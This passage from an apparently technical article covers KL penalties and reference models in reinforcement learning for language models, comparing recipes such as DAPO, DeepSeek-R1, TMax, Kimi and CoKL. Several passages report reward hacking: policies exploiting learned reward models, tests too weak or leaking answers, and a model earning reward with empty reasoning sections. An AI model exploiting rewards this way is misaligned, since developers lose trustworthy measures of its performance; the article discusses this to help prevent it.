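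They also measured KL from the original SFT model. At low KL, fixed and moving references gave similar quality. With a moving reference, quality peaked at a higher level and at a larger KL than with a fixed one. Changing β alone did not reproduce this. The best KL ceiling for a run with a fixed reference may therefore be too strict for one with updates, so a developer who adds updates should plot quality against KL again.

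*sDPO* (2024) takes a related approach, training in stages and using better-aligned models as references in the later ones. In a preliminary test, the researchers tuned 7-billion-parameter models against three references: the SFT model itself, a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned with DPO. The last gave the best result. When training starts from a model other than the reference, the KL is above zero from the first step, and part of the training moves the policy towards the reference.

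### Where each round of RLHF should start

In each round of iterated RLHF, people compare responses from the latest policy, the developer trains a new reward model, and reinforcement learning runs again. Each round needs a starting policy, which usually serves as that round's reference model too.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three choices over four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They tuned a 410-million-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with β = 0.0001.

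Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most robust choice, especially when the reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Continuing from the last policy was the worst. The policy's KL from the SFT model grew over the rounds, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final parameters gave steady improvement, and worked better with a larger reward model, but could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly.

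At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, so the experiment mainly tests where to start training and provides little evidence about where to anchor the penalty. The lesson still applies to resets, because a reset builds the policy's current faults into the reference. Restarting from the SFT model discards those faults, while new comparisons preserve what the developer has learned. However, each round has to repeat the useful changes, and Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how far the policy can improve.

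### Why many recipes dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour only slightly, whereas learning to write long chains of reasoning requires large changes. It therefore considers the KL term unnecessary and removes it. This argument explains why a tight limit would hinder training, but not why it is safe to have no limit. The stronger reason is DAPO's reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 if it does not.

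With a learned reward model, a large distance from the reference model is a rough sign that the score may be wrong. A check that compares the final answer with the known correct answer works equally well however unusual the solution is. With such a check, the KL penalty discourages new solutions without making the score more accurate.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tended to exploit them in large-scale training. They did use preference rewards in R1's second reinforcement learning stage, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

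Even so, a checkable reward covers only what the check tests. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, even though its training included a small KL penalty. For R1, the developers added a reward for using one language, which slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning more readable.

The check can also be wrong. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of tasks for training agents that work in a computer terminal, then used a language model to audit the tests. The audit flagged 76.4 percent of tasks for tests too weak to enforce the correct solution and 10.9 percent for leaking the answer. The researchers repaired the faulty tasks where they could and discarded the rest. Developers should therefore verify that the reward is exact before dropping the penalty on that basis.

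#### Agent training in 2026

Recipes for agents have gone further and dropped the reference penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model for software engineering, removes it "to accelerate RL improvement", as quoted in Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. Lambert also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, but he gives no reason for that choice.

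The absence of a named reference does not mean the absence of any anchor. Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse the loss that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, which is essentially

[β · log(π/π_old) − (r − average reward for the prompt)]²

If a response scores 0.5 above average and β is 1, the loss is lowest when the response is about 1.65 times as probable as it was under π_old, the policy that generated it. The loss therefore pulls the new policy towards a recent one, much like a KL penalty whose reference model is reset often.

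The clearest published trade-off comes from the TMax team. Lambert, a team member, says that a small KL penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. With that recipe, a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 20.5 to 29.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of terminal tasks. Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps, evaluated every 100, and reported the checkpoint that scored best on a separate benchmark, partly because runs on some datasets collapsed later. Selecting a checkpoint this way gives some of the protection against collapse that a penalty would.

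#### Cases for a small penalty

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about spatial relationships in video easily collapsed without a KL penalty, while a penalty with a coefficient of β = 0.0001 prevented the collapse. The researchers suggest that the type of task may be responsible. The model also earned reward without useful reasoning. Some responses had an empty reasoning section, and after the researchers added a reward for length, some had additional empty sections.

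Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that the case against the KL penalty applies mainly to pretrained models that have had no supervised tuning. Their model could already write coherent reasoning, so there was more worth preserving. In their tests, a penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the loss of entropy compared with no penalty. DAPO's wider clipping range also slowed it, and they used both.

These results come from different models and tasks, and none establishes a general rule. Huang, Jiang and colleagues observed in November 2026 that recipes for leading open models still show little consensus, even on which objective to optimise.

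### Limiting drift from the sampler

In agent training, the more urgent problem is often the distance between the policy that generates responses and the one being updated. Lambert attributes this distance to tasks with 20 or more turns, samples from older checkpoints, and numerical differences between generation and training software. In TMax, training was stable when the model took fewer than five turns and less stable when it took more than ten.

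The token ratio that PPO clips is a poor measure of how much the next-token distribution has changed when the token is rare. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, far outside the usual clipping range, although the distribution has hardly changed. If another token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the ratio is a less extreme 0.67, but 30 percent of the total probability has moved to other tokens.

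TMax uses Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which estimates the total variation distance between the sampling policy and the current one. It merges all tokens except the sampled one into a single category, so the distance is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability: 0.001 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. If the distance is too large, the code masks the token, removing it from the update. Lambert describes similar masking in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Ivison and colleagues also compute the model's final layer at higher numerical precision to reduce the mismatch between the two programs.

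These methods are trust regions, so they replace the penalty's stabilising effect but not its limit on total change.

### Forgetting without a penalty

If nothing limits total change, the model might lose abilities that the new task does not use. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), suggests that reinforcement learning has some built-in protection against this. As Lambert summarises it, a curve based only on the KL between the original and tuned models accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Among policies that solved the new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the original, even with no KL penalty.

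The researchers attribute this entirely to on-policy data, the responses a model generates during its own training. Reinforcement learning that favours a model's own correct solutions can raise its accuracy from 20 to 100 percent at a reverse KL of only 1.6 nats. Supervised training on a solution the model would write once in a million tries could lead to a reverse KL of 13.8 nats.

The KL is measured on prompts from the new task, so a developer can predict forgetting without data from old tasks. It is the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the original model, while the usual penalty uses the reverse KL.

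This KL also rises when the model stops making mistakes. If the original model is wrong on the new task 80 percent of the time and the tuned model 1 percent, the forward KL is at least 3.2 nats, even if nothing useful has been lost. A high value is a reason to test old abilities. A strong correlation in one set of experiments doesn't establish a safe threshold for others.

#### Protecting old abilities directly

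*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* presents CoKL, a method that avoids penalising that kind of improvement by protecting only the reference's mix of correct answers. The researchers tested it on Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. During the chat stage, CoKL also used stored mathematics problems with correct answers from the reference.

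Each cell in the table gives the mathematics score, then the chat score. For mathematics, 100 is the model's score before chat training and 0 is its score after chat training with no KL term. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training with no KL term.

| Term added during chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
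| Reverse KL | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

Forward KL preserved more mathematical ability than reverse KL at every model size, and CoKL preserved only slightly more than forward KL. CoKL's advantage was clearer in chat for the smallest model. When the researchers removed the part of CoKL that trains on the reference model's correct answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 75 to 4, so most of the protection seems to come from continued training on old problems.

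These scores are compatible with *RL's Razor*. Reinforcement learning without a penalty still lost some mathematical ability, but the scale sets that loss to 100 points whatever its size. If the unpenalised 4-billion-parameter model lost very little, a modest further decline could produce the score of −340.

### Keep, refresh or drop

A frozen SFT reference is the safest choice when the reward comes from a learned preference model, and it gives the developer a single measure of total drift. A run that mixes preference rewards with automatic checks still needs the frozen reference for the preference prompts, so it may be worth applying the KL penalty only to those prompts.

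Refreshing the reference makes sense when held-out quality is still improving but the penalty has begun to limit further gains, or when the developer has trained a new reward model on the current policy's responses. The new reference should be the last checkpoint that passed held-out tests. If scores have just fallen or KL has just jumped, the latest policy may be damaged, and copying it could leave the new reference with the same damage.

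Before the first reset, the developer should also set a limit on total KL from the original model. If that limit is 20 nats and four rounds will push in the same direction, the t² rule allows only 20/4², or 1.25 nats, per round. The rule assumes normally distributed rewards, so the developer still has to measure the total after every round.

Dropping the penalty is reasonable when an audited check covers most of what matters, the task requires large changes to the model, and the developer can test for side effects. It also frees the memory a second model would occupy and saves one pass over every response. If the run collapses, a sensible first step is to add a penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 to 0.001 and control the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer more tightly.

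#### What to monitor at β = 0

The developer should keep the original model on disk even if training never loads it. The fixed prompts for measuring KL at each checkpoint should include ordinary requests as well as the training task, because a model can stay close to the original on one while drifting from it on the other.

During training, the most useful warning signs are a growing difference between the sampler's and trainer's token probabilities, falling entropy, and more responses that reach the length limit. For agents, plotting these signs by number of turns can show whether long tasks are causing the problem.

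Held-out tests should cover old abilities, safety behaviour and writing quality, because a mathematics or coding check doesn't reward them. The developer should also read a sample of responses that passed the check and look for any that should have failed, because without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the policy from using an exploit it has found.
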